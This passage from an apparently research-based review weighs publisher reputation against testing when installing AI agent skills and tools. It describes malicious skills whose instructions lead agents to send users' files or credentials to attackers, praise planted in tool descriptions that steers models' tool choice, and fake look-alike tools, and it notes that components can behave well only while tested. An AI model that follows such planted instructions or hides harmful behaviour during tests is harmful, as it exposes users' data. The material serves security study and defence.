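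Random selection justifies the bound only for those 5,971 listings. The researchers excluded the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody uses. They examined one version of each skill, so the bound does not cover later updates. It also does not cover a new publisher who behaves differently from the 2,392 in the sample.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers would have recognised every threat they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers who see a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The rule of three can take this into account. If reviewers recognise a share s of the threats in front of them, the bound becomes

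p < 3/(n × s)

If reviewers recognised only half of all threats, the bound would be 4.3% instead of 2.1%. If a component behaves well whenever it is under test, a test that relies on watching it run will detect none of the threats (s = 0), so no number of clean runs provides a bound.

Independent researchers would also have trouble repeating this study. Metano Labs, where three of the authors work, built the scanner and keeps its prompts, scoring rules and verdicts on individual listings private. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% received the same verdict. Most changes involved listings already near the flagging threshold, but two benign listings became flagged. Repeatability is an advantage of testing only if the tester publishes the method and the method gives stable results.

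### When testing costs more than the component is worth

The strongest practical objection to all this is the expense. Suppose that one update in 1,000 is harmful, that a test catches 80% of harmful updates, and that each one would cost the user $10,000. Testing an update then prevents an average loss of

0.001 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $8

A user who has to pay $40 for the test would do better to skip it. If the PDF skill is updated every month, testing each update would cost $480 a year, which may be more than the skill is worth to that user. But if the skill can reach something worth $1 million, the same test would prevent an average loss of $800 and be well worth its price.

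Some skills are also impractical to test. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a system that generates test tasks from skills and considers the resources needed to build each task. It generates no tasks for some skills because they depend on personal preference, unpredictable surroundings or demanding hardware. For example, a program can check whether a table matches the original more easily than whether a user will like a poster.

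Metere points out that without verification, a person must approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email, that an agent takes while using a skill. People who face too many of these requests soon approve them without reading. Under Metere's scheme, a skill that has passed testing doesn't need approval each time it takes an irreversible action it declared, so the tests would save users' time and attention. Metere sketches how to evaluate the scheme but reports no results.

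Installers can save money by basing how thoroughly they test a skill on what it can access. Pandey and colleagues found 397 listings that could both read credentials and send data over the network, few enough for people to read by hand. An installer could reserve full retests for updates that add a capability, but might then miss a harmful change that uses only existing capabilities. Staying on an old, tested version avoids the expense of retesting but means missing security fixes.

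Users can also share the cost. If 1,000 people rely on the same $40 test, each one's share is four cents, and the hash lets them confirm that they have the files the tester examined. They no longer need to know the skill's publisher, but most of them will not repeat the test, so they need a reason to trust the tester. Metere's scheme accounts for this with a list of approved signers and a limit on the level of verification each may vouch for.

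## The case for combining both and limiting the damage

Relying on shared tests still means judging the tester's reputation. Supporters of the third position accept this and use both kinds of evidence, because reputation and tests tend to fail in different cases. A test may expose malware published from a stolen account with a good record, and a publisher's lack of a record is a reason for caution even when the malware behaves well during a test. Some attackers will get past both checks, so supporters also restrict what a component can access while it runs.

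Xiong and Zhang recommend keeping different kinds of evidence separate. Publisher details help users find components, a review shows what the files contain, limits on the user's machine control what a component can do, and monitoring shows what it did. Complete publisher details can't replace a review, and agreement among scanners doesn't prove them right. A single trust score hides these differences, because 80 out of 100 could describe a well-tested skill from an unknown publisher or an untested one from a famous company, and the two need different precautions.

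Metere also rejects a continuous score in favor of four fixed levels: unverified, declared, tested and formal. With a continuous score, an agent could argue itself into granting more access one small step at a time. A skill counts as declared when an approved signer has examined it and vouches that it does nothing beyond its declared capabilities. To count as tested, it must also pass a set of adversarial tests. The operator sets the level before the agent starts, and the agent cannot raise it during a session.

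### Reputation and certification in a trading-card market

Online trade in collectible cards provides evidence on how reputation and testing work together. In *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, Kido and Ohtsubo (2026) studied 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards, posted by 60,386 sellers between June and December 2025. A card's value depends on its condition, which buyers cannot verify from a listing. Sellers can pay an outside company to grade the card, describe its condition themselves for free (for example, as "near mint"), or make no claim. They used outside grading in 4% of listings, described the condition themselves in 33%, and made no claim in 63%.

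Sellers with stronger eBay feedback were more likely to grade their own cards and less likely to pay for grading. Among graded cards, outside certification was most common when the seller had a weak reputation and the card was valuable. In Kido and Ohtsubo's statistical model of completed sales, each one-unit rise in a seller's reputation score was associated with a price, relative to market value, about 8% higher for self-graded cards and about 7% lower for certified cards. They had expected no effect on certified cards, and suggest that reputable sellers accept smaller margins on them to sell more.

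They explain the main pattern with a simple model. A good card is worth V, a bad one is worth nothing, and a share π₀ of cards are good, so a card with no claim sells for π₀V. A seller who passes off a bad card as good receives V but loses φρ in future business, where ρ is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1 and φ is the severity of the penalty. Lying does not pay if

V − φρ < π₀V

V < φρ/(1 − π₀)

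With the paper's values of φ = 0.5 and π₀ = 0.3, a seller with a reputation of 0.2 can make fully believable claims about cards worth up to 0.14. At a reputation of 0.8, the limit is 0.57. Above the limit, buyers only partly believe the seller. If certification costs 0.2, sellers of good cards prefer to pay for it once the card's value exceeds 0.43 at the lower reputation and 0.86 at the higher.

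Certification may also help honest newcomers. When Kido and Ohtsubo extended the model to repeated sales, they found that without access to certification, sellers who started with little reputation lied so often that their reputation fell to zero. Affordable certification let them sell good cards and build a record. This remains a prediction because the data do not follow individual sellers over time.

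Installers face a similar problem, since the publisher knows more than they do and can make claims for free. The resemblance is closest for unintentional defects that users notice quickly. It is much weaker for malware, because a publisher can change a skill after a test, and theft can go unnoticed for months and cost users far more than a bad card. Unlike bad cards in the model, which never pass grading, bad software sometimes passes tests. Publishers who give their components away also can't recover a certification fee through the sale price.

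The study also did not check whether the cards matched their descriptions. It supports using reputation for low-stakes choices and outside tests for valuable goods from little-known sellers, but it cannot show how much malware either method would stop.

### Adding a publisher's record to a test result

Suppose that 1% of components are malicious, and that a test flags 87% of the malicious ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 components, it flags 87 of the 100 malicious ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A flagged component therefore has about a 31% chance of being malicious (87/285), compared with about 0.13% for one that passes (13/9,715).

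Now add the new-account signal from the earlier example, found in 80% of malicious components and 20% of harmless ones, with its likelihood ratio of 4:

odds after a pass and a warning sign = (13/9,702) × 4 ≈ 0.0054

If the publisher's account is new, the chance that a component is malicious despite passing the test rises to about 0.5%, which is still lower than the 1% chance before the test. Rejecting every component from a new account after it passes would turn away about 190 harmless components for each malicious one, so a closer review makes more sense than a ban.

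An attacker who learns how the test works may be able to defeat it. If malicious components then pass as often as harmless ones, a component that passes still has a 1% chance of being malicious, the same as before the test. The publisher's record still helps, because that chance rises to 3.9% if the publisher's account is new.

| Evidence | Chance of malice if the test works | Chance of malice if the attacker has defeated the test |
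|---|---|---|
| Pass, publisher not considered | 0.13% | 1% |
| Pass, new account | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Fail, publisher not considered | 31% | 1% |
| Fail, new account | 64% | 3.9% |

Multiplying the two pieces of evidence assumes that their errors are independent, which in this example means that the test catches the same share of malicious components from old accounts as from new ones. But an attacker with enough skill or money may both obtain an old account and hide the malware from the test.

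The effect can be large. Of the 100 malicious components, 20 come from older accounts. If the test's 13 misses were spread evenly, between two and three would come from those accounts, and a component that passed from an older account would have a 0.03% chance of being malicious. If all 13 came from older accounts, the chance would be 0.17%, five times as high. That is also higher than the 0.13% for a pass alone, so the older account would offer no reassurance. Adding a second scanner would not solve this if both scanners missed the same tricks.

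### Reputation for a particular task

Even a genuine record may cover the wrong kind of work. A publisher with ten good PDF tools has shown little about whether it can store passwords safely. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) examines when it helps to give AI agents a separate score for each kind of task.

Xia and Wang used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated phone, payment, music and other apps, and a program checks the outcome. Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743, while choosing the best agent for each app gave 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, the gain shrank from 0.041 to 0.010. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Xia and Wang picked the best agents using the same results on which they scored them. The agents also ran on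 old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and the gains might be larger with more specialised agents.

Separate scores leave less evidence behind each one. A system can compensate by borrowing evidence from related tasks and giving it a smaller weight, β. If an agent has few results on phone tasks, for example, its note-taking results can help:

estimated phone score = (phone points + β × note points) ÷ (phone attempts + β × note attempts)

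Each attempt earns between 0 and 1 point. Xia and Wang set β, the weight given to note-taking results, at 0.1, so ten note-taking attempts count as much as one phone attempt. But an agent that has never tried a phone task has no phone points or attempts to count, so β cancels out and one perfect note-taking result gives the agent a perfect estimated phone score. In a simulated attack, the system sent phone tasks to an agent that could not do them, and the shortfall compared with the best choice rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. Lowering β or capping the borrowed evidence did not prevent this.

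A simple rule stopped this version of the attack: the system borrowed no evidence until an agent had attempted at least one phone task. The attacker could get around the rule by deliberately failing one phone task and completing 64 note-taking tasks perfectly, for an estimated score of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two or more failures, 64 note-taking tasks were no longer enough. The rule makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. It also depends on results that a program can check, which are hard to obtain for work such as writing or translation.

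Direct evidence about a component should matter most when its publisher enters a new field. If a publisher known for PDF tools releases its first password manager, the password manager needs its own security test, however good the publisher's other tools are.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes how a company can set its trust in an agent separately for each task. An agent starts by only drafting actions. At the next level, a person approves each action. The agent can then move to acting alone while a person checks a sample, and finally to acting freely with a later audit. A sales agent might assess potential customers freely but only draft contract terms. Legal commitments and large refunds remain restricted at every level. The paper does not specify how an agent's results should move it up or down.

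### Separate records for feedback and independent checks

Agent markets could also show buyers a seller's reputation alongside its test results. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed separate blockchain registries for agents' identities, feedback from clients and results from independent validators. A validator might repeat the agent's work, with its own money at risk if it reports falsely. Clients would use stronger checks for riskier tasks, so feedback might be enough for ordering a pizza but not for a medical diagnosis. In a later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the developers acknowledge that registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

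The full design is not yet on the market. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records, but no validation registry in operation. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide published by the blockchain company Alchemy, reported in September that developers had withdrawn the validation registry for further work.

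That leaves clients with feedback, but on each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback records Xiong and colleagues examined included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. They also traced between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers to shared sources of funds, which suggests that the same people may control many accounts.

A single fake top rating was typically enough to push an agent's average above 90, at a median cost of $0.0027 to $0.055. The registry also accepts extreme numbers. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

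Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, try to make manipulation expensive by using payments instead of ratings. They collected records of 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The median payment was one cent, so an independent evaluator with a minimum charge of $1 would cost at least 100 times as much as a typical purchase.

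Anduin starts with the providers that a buyer already pays. It finds their other customers and looks at where else those customers spend money. An attacker can invent thousands of customers, but they count only if they pay the buyer's existing providers. The attacker's score can never exceed the total of those payments.

The researchers tested several ranking methods on 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. They measured how often each method ranked that provider first and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first for every buyer.

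| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's existing providers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin's strongest method | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin was about as accurate as counting shared customers and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The attack would cost 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent over 90 days, but that is only about $10 per buyer. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone would cost $291. These sums may deter someone who hopes to earn a few cents per sale, but not someone who can steal a buyer's savings.

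The protection also depends on the attacker controlling none of the buyer's existing providers, because an attacker can pay a provider it controls and keep the money. New buyers have no payment history for Anduin to use, and new providers have no rating until a connected customer pays them. A payment shows only that somebody bought a service, not that the service was good or safe.

### Limiting what a component can reach

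When the evidence is wrong, the loss depends on what the component can reach. Suppose the PDF skill passes the test in the earlier example and can reach assets worth $10,000. If the chance that it is malicious is 0.13%, the expected loss is about $13. That rises to $100 if the attacker has defeated the test. But if the skill can reach only documents worth $200, the expected loss is $2 even if the attacker has defeated the test.

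The principle of least privilege, set out by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975, is to give each program only the access it needs for its job. *SkillGuard* (2026) applies the principle to agent skills, much as Android handles app permissions. A skill declares the capabilities it needs, and a separate program checks requests against a policy. It can allow an operation, block it or ask the user to confirm.

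The PDF skill might be allowed to read one folder and write to another, with no access to passwords or the network. If someone stole its publisher's account and released a malicious update, the skill's own scripts could not send the user's documents away. This protection would work even if nobody noticed that the update was malicious, as long as the user did not grant the skill more access.

Fixed permissions can still be too generous. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action by the same skill can be appropriate for one task and excessive for another. Uploading a PDF makes sense when the user asks to share it, but not when the user asks how many pages it has. *SkillScope* therefore compares each action with the user's current request. This check is more precise, but it requires the system to interpret the request correctly.

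Least privilege cannot prevent a component from misusing access it needs. A skill that sends email can send a private message to the wrong person. The PDF skill can change the bank account number on an invoice, and the user may then pay a thief. Neither action requires extra permission, and an accidental defect could cause similar harm.

Even if a PDF skill has no network access, its instructions could lead the agent to email a document from the agent's own account. The limits therefore have to cover the agent while it uses the skill. Two restricted skills can together cause a similar problem if one reads confidential files and passes the contents to the other, which can send messages.

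*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skill libraries, notes that security can fail at any stage from publication to later use alongside other skills. It recommends eight kinds of control, including scans before admission, permission lists, runtime limits and procedures for removing bad skills. Installers can also use a cooldown, rejecting any release younger than a set age so that others have time to find problems.

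Limits on access work best for components with narrow jobs. A coding agent that installs packages and deploys software needs to run commands, use credentials and reach the internet. Its user can restrict it to one project and a test environment, but once the agent has permission to change the live system, a malicious component that controls the agent can change that system too.

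## Does a publisher's record predict malicious releases?

The new-account figures in the earlier worked examples were hypothetical. In real data on agent skills, a handful of accounts released most of the skills that researchers have confirmed as malicious. However, the researchers identified those accounts by examining the skills, and an installer usually has to decide before anyone has done that. There is much less evidence that a publisher's record helps at that stage.

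### A handful of accounts

The best-known case is ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub that the security company Koi Security disclosed on 1 February 2026. According to Li and colleagues, the attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their own download counts. The skills installed programs that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and developers' login keys for other machines and services. By 5 February, the security group Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. One account had published 677 of them, or 57%.

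Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, examined 66,157 ClawHub skills they collected on 20 April. Their scanner reads a skill's instructions and code together, so it can detect when the instructions tell the agent to run a "backup" script that sends the user's file to a stranger's server. It flagged 2,473 skills. The researchers ran those skills, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. Two accounts published 552 of the 627 (88%), and a third, zaycv, published another 20.

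Other registries show a similar pattern. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills found in public GitHub repositories. They searched for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matching skills in isolation with fake credentials. Two reviewers then examined the 762 skills that triggered an alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious. A single actor was behind 85 of these (54%), which impersonated well-known brands and shared 26 identical lines of text, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials.

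### Why the totals differ

Even counts from the same marketplace in the same week can differ. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 76 malicious skills, mainly from an archive of ClawHub, in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Snyk. They published that figure on 5 February, when the ClawHavoc count was already 1,184.

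| Source of the count | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Largest publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc investigators, cited by Li and colleagues | – | At least 1,184 | 677 skills |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | More than 40 skills |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 (0.95%) | 354 skills |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | 85 skills |

Snyk's researchers did not have time to review every skill their scanners flagged, so 76 is not an estimate of the total. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under other names or accounts separately. Zhao's team could find only skills that were public in April. Takedowns after February may explain why the team confirmed fewer malicious skills than the ClawHavoc investigators, even though the registry had grown several times larger.

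Liu's team set a stricter standard by requiring harmful behaviour to appear during a run of at most 60 seconds. They checked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 78 more in total. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in the time allowed. The figure of 157 is therefore a lower limit.

Some of the skills in these counts may not be real attacks. Zhao and colleagues' main example of a malicious skill is a presentation-editing skill from a GitHub repository called "promptinject-agent-skills", which sounds like a research demonstration. The counts may also overlap, so adding them could count some skills twice.

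### What a known bad account is worth

This concentration helps a registry, because removing a few publishers can remove most of the malicious skills. Malicious skills made up 0.95% of Zhao's April collection, but would have made up only 0.11% without the two largest malicious publishers. By 15 July, ClawHub no longer listed any of the malicious skills from those two accounts, and only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable there.

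A record of malicious releases helps installers only if someone has exposed the account before they install its skills. Snyk's February report linked the account zaycv to a party that had created more than 40 malicious skills, yet Zhao's team still found 20 malicious skills from the account in April. Anyone who had searched for its name would have had good reason to avoid them. But those 20 were only 3% of the malicious skills in the April collection.

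A malicious publisher's record also looks clean until someone examines its releases. Snyk's researchers found that attackers often upload many malicious skills at once, so an account may have published hundreds before anyone examines the first.

Publishing in bulk could be a warning sign, but none of these studies reports how often honest publishers do it. The twelve ClawHavoc accounts averaged about 99 malicious skills each, and a registry could easily see that an account had released dozens of nearly identical skills. An honest company might also publish dozens of similar skills, one for each service it supports. Liu's team found a combination of features in 98% of the skills from their largest actor and only 7% of the other malicious skills. This helps to identify one attacker's work but does not show how to tell malicious skills from harmless ones.

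The number of skills an account lists is also a poor guide to harm, because one popular skill can do more damage than hundreds that nobody installs. In July 2026, according to Li and colleagues, one malicious skill on Skills.sh accumulated more than 1.7 million installations before the platforms removed it.

### Account age

At the time of ClawHavoc, anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody could have distinguished the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance, because no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. They base this on ClawHub's rules and do not compare the twelve accounts with a sample of honest ones. The accounts might have differed in some way nobody checked, such as earlier GitHub activity.

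Every publisher had to satisfy the one-week rule, so an account more than a week old was equally common among malicious and honest publishers (a likelihood ratio of 1) and did not help installers tell them apart. Exact account ages could still help if malicious accounts tended to be only slightly older than the minimum.

Such a rule also does little to hinder attackers who open their accounts in advance. A limit on how much a new account can publish would be a greater obstacle. With a limit of ten skills per account, the ClawHavoc attackers would have needed 119 accounts to publish 1,184 skills. But the limit would also delay honest companies with many skills to release, and attackers might automate account creation.

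In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, along with the publishers' account ages, follower counts and numbers of repositories. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. But their definition of a vulnerability covers deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that are merely risky, and they say their scanner cannot reliably separate the three. If skills from new accounts had more vulnerabilities by this measure, the reason could be inexperience rather than malice. The study also examined skills at a single point in time, so it cannot show which publishers later released something malicious.

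### Metadata in an older registry

PyPI has a longer history than the skill marketplaces, and researchers have tested more signals there. In an older study, Samaana, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages*, compared 138 malicious packages with 5,193 of the registry's most popular ones. They found a valid author email address in 87% of the popular packages and 46% of the malicious ones. The address was therefore missing or invalid in 13% and 54% respectively, which gives a likelihood ratio of

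54% ÷ 13% ≈ 4.2

If 1% of all packages are malicious, the odds for a package without a valid address become

(1/99) × 4.2 ≈ 0.042

That is a chance of about 4%. A valid address would lower the chance from 1% to about 0.5%. The same calculation works for other details the researchers recorded.

| Warning sign | Popular packages | Malicious packages | Likelihood ratio | Chance of malice, starting from 1% |
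|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valid author email | 13% | 54% | 4.2 | 4.0% |
| No valid homepage | 27% | 80% | 3.0 | 2.9% |
| Only default packaging settings | 45% | 79% | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent licence information | 1% | 66% | 66 | 40% |

The licence figure shows the problem with using popular packages as the comparison. They tend to have careful maintainers, whereas an ordinary harmless package may be someone's unfinished weekend project. Samaana and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of PyPI packages lack a clear licence. If 10% of ordinary harmless packages had inconsistent licence information, the likelihood ratio would drop from 66 to 6.6 and the chance of malice from 40% to about 6%. The email signal could weaken similarly. If 40% of ordinary harmless packages lacked a valid address, the lack of one would raise the chance of malice from 1% to only about 1.4%.

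The researchers also tested their full model, which combines these details with features of the code, on 397 randomly chosen PyPI packages and 143 further malicious ones. It raised no false alarms on the ordinary packages but missed 38 of the malicious ones, all of them copies of popular packages with harmful code added. An attacker can also easily supply a valid email address, so this signal mostly catches careless attackers.

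### When the score already contains the answer

*SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader measure called SourceRank. This score, from the website Libraries.io, adds up 18 facts about a package, such as whether it is at least six months old, whether it has several versions, and how many stars and contributors its repository has. Other researchers had used the score to select packages or judge their reliability.

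The scores clearly separated malicious from harmless packages in an existing collection of known examples. Montaruli and colleagues then collected 122,398 newly uploaded PyPI packages over 80 days, of which 210 (0.17%) were malicious. In this new sample, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily.

The main reason was that SourceRank subtracts five points once Libraries.io learns that a registry has removed a package. That penalty helped identify malicious packages in the older collection, but only 6 of the 210 malicious packages among the new ones were marked as removed, even after five months. A score can therefore look like a good predictor in past data because it includes information that nobody had when the package first appeared.

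The best result on the new packages was an F1 score of 14.87%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged packages that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious packages that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A method with 15% precision and 15% recall, for example, has an F1 of 15%. It would miss 85% of malicious packages, and 85% of its warnings would be false. Flagging every package would give an F1 of only 0.34% because so few are malicious. SourceRank therefore contains some information, but far too little to use for deciding which packages to install.

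A dedicated malware detector appears to do better than SourceRank. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a trial of an automated detector that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms, so slightly more than half of its warnings were correct. The comparison is loose because the packages were different and these figures do not show how many malicious ones the detector missed.

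### Popularity and continued listing

Snyk's results give limited support for choosing popular skills. Its scanners raised no critical alerts among the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, but flagged 5.3% of all ClawHub skills for malicious code and 10.9% for suspicious downloads. By the rule of three, no alerts among 100 skills is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. The comparison also involves two marketplaces, so popularity may not explain the difference. Snyk's researchers assumed that the 100 popular skills were legitimate when they calculated their scanners' false-alarm rate, so the lack of alerts is not independent evidence that those skills are safe. They also warn against relying on popularity because they have seen malicious skills with substantial download counts.

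Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features of a ClawHub listing predict that it will stay on the registry: downloads, whether the skill has stars, whether it has more than one version, the number of versions, the number of files, whether it includes scripts, and the number of scripts. They first looked for associations in a sample from March, then checked which of the 65,175 listings from 22 June were still present in mid-July. They repeated this second analysis for the 31,031 listings that dated from 20 March or earlier.

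The table shows five of the features on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means listings that stayed tended to have more of the feature than listings that disappeared, and a number near zero means little difference.

| Feature | March sample | All June listings | Older June listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | −0.19 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| Has stars | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.21 |
| More than one version | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
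| Number of versions | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Includes scripts | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

None of the seven features was a stable predictor. In the full June group, listings with more downloads were more likely to remain, but among the older listings, those with more downloads were more likely to disappear. A registry that based a trust score on the March results would have given weight to version history, which made almost no difference three months later.

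Disappearance is also a weak stand-in for malice. A publisher can withdraw a harmless skill, moderators can remove one for reasons unrelated to malware, and a malicious skill can stay listed because nobody has noticed it. Only 1,601 listings disappeared between June and July, and the comparison excludes any malicious skill that ClawHub removed before 22 June. Xiong and Zhang's results are a reason to distrust scores based on popularity and version counts. However, they did not test account age or the publisher's earlier releases, so we don't know whether a publisher's history would predict malicious releases better.

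### A study that could answer the question

No published study appears to have recorded publishers' account ages, affiliations and earlier releases and then followed them to see who released malware, or to have compared how well those signals and tests predicted the same later incidents. Kalu and colleagues propose comparing attacked projects with similar ones that had no known incident. Their study could estimate likelihood ratios if it used only information from before each attack. But because it would start from known attacks, it could not show what share of all releases from new accounts are malicious.

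A cohort study could. Researchers would take every new release on a registry for a year, whether or not anyone suspected it. On the day of release, they would:

- save the files, since the registry might later delete them
- record the account's age, any verified affiliation, its earlier releases and how many of those moderators had removed
- run a fixed set of security tests

The researchers would then wait another year and establish which releases were malicious. Reviewers should not know who published each release. They should also examine a random sample of releases that nobody had reported, because moderators may look harder at new accounts and so find more malware there even if old accounts release just as much. The researchers should analyse stolen accounts separately.

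Researchers could compare the two grounds for trust fairly by assuming a fixed amount of review time. For example, if a registry's staff can read 100 releases a week, researchers could compare how many malicious ones the staff would find by choosing releases according to the publisher's record, the test results or both. They should develop each method on earlier releases and measure it on later ones, so that knowledge of the outcomes doesn't influence the method.

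Researchers would also have to count publishers, not just releases. Suppose that 9 of the 12 ClawHavoc accounts had been less than a month old, compared with 20% of honest accounts. The likelihood ratio would be 3.75. But with only 12 accounts, the true share of new accounts among such attackers could be from 43% to 95% (with 95% confidence), and the ratio from 2.1 to 4.7. If 75% of the 1,184 skills had also come from new accounts, a researcher who treated each skill as a separate case would wrongly conclude that the share was accurate to within 2.5 percentage points. Even a margin of 10 points would require about 72 malicious publishers, six times as many as in ClawHavoc, so the study would probably have to cover several registries.

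## Can a good record be faked, or built up in order to be abused?

Stars, account ages and past releases are useful evidence only while they are hard for attackers to imitate. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) opens with social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The best signals are harder for an attacker to produce than for an honest publisher. An honest publisher builds up years of useful releases through ordinary work, while an attacker has to produce them solely for the attack.

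The table ranks five signals from cheapest to most expensive. The order is approximate because nobody appears to have priced all five.

| Signal | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Praise or an "official" label in the description | Type a sentence |
| Account age | Open an account and wait |
| Stars | Buy them, usually in batches of 50 or 100 |
| Downloads or installs | Inflate the count, or copy a component that people already want |
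| Years of useful work | Do the work |

### Claims in a component's own description

An agent choosing between tools usually sees each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, all written by the publisher. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of identical tools and added a sentence to one description in each pair. They ran 258 requests from a standard benchmark twice each, swapping the order of the tools, because the models favoured whichever came first.

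The table shows how often each model correctly used the tool with the added claim, divided by how often it correctly used the tool without the claim. A ratio of 1 means the claim made no difference.

| Added claim | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective tool and the model should call it whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| It is actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Google developed it | 1.43 | 0.99 |
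| It has over 1,000 GitHub stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The last three claims imitate signals that human installers look for, but the researchers made them up. The two models, both old, differed a lot. GPT-4.1 responded to Google's name, while Qwen2.5-7B did not. Across ten models, tools described as actively maintained still had a correct usage rate of 61.8%, compared with 30.5% for the originals.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a similar experiment on two newer but small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model received one request and two tools, and had to call exactly one of the tools. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The praise consisted of superlatives such as "world-class", claims of popularity, endorsements by unnamed experts, and promises of delighted users. None of it contained a number or described what the tool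 could do.

All four kinds together raised the share of trials in which the model chose the praised tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A superlative alone raised it by 31 and 39 points. A checkable detail alone, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, worked about as well as one superlative. For nano, the detail did 3.2 points worse, with a 95% interval from 9.1 points worse to 2.7 better. For mini, the difference was 0.4 points, with a much wider interval.

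A checkable claim ought to count for more, because users can catch a publisher who gets it wrong. But the models in this experiment could not check any claims, so the result does not show how they would choose if they could test a tool or look up its publisher.

Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. In one task, the user wanted to email 120 people, but the praised tool could reach only three. Across four applications with numerical limits like this, praise raised nano's choice of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. Across two applications, it raised mini's from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. More importantly for security, praise shifted choices towards tools that asked for unnecessary access to data by at most three percentage points. However, the requests in those trials explicitly stated that the task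 needed no personal data, which real users rarely mention.

Changing the listings was the most effective remedy. When Wang put the limits in separate fields and removed the sales text, nano chose the adequate tool in 88% of trials, up from 49%. In an earlier exploratory study of five models, warning the agent that some tools came from commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect of the combined praise also appeared on three kinds of task that Wang had held back until the end. Wang still regards the main results as provisional because independent ratings of the phrases are incomplete.

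*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tested labels such as "[official]", "[enterprise]" and "v2" as part of a stronger attack. In each of ten rounds, a language model wrote five fake tools that had descriptions but no working code, adapting them to the agent's previous choice. A program then copied the input format of a genuine tool, replaced some letters in the names with look-alikes and added a label. The agent searched a pool of 300 genuine tools plus the fakes and chose from the ten best matches. The paper tested four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards, and used Llama-3.1 8B for its main results.

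After 1,000 trials, they could say with 95% confidence that the agent had at most about a 20% chance of choosing a suitable tool in all ten rounds. That sounds worse than it is for a single choice. If q is the chance of choosing well in one round, and the rounds are independent, then

q¹⁰ = 0.20

q = 0.20^(1/10) ≈ 0.85

An agent that chose well 85% of the time would therefore produce the same figure. (The rounds were not independent, since the fakes adapted to the agent.) Some failures also occurred because fakes pushed every suitable tool out of the top ten matches. When the researchers guaranteed a suitable tool among the ten, the upper limit was still below 50%. The main results don't separate the effect of the "[official]" label from that of the other changes.

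### Bought stars

A user can give a star on GitHub for free, and many people sell or exchange them. He and colleagues looked for fake stars in records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contained 326 million stars. Their detector searches for two patterns:

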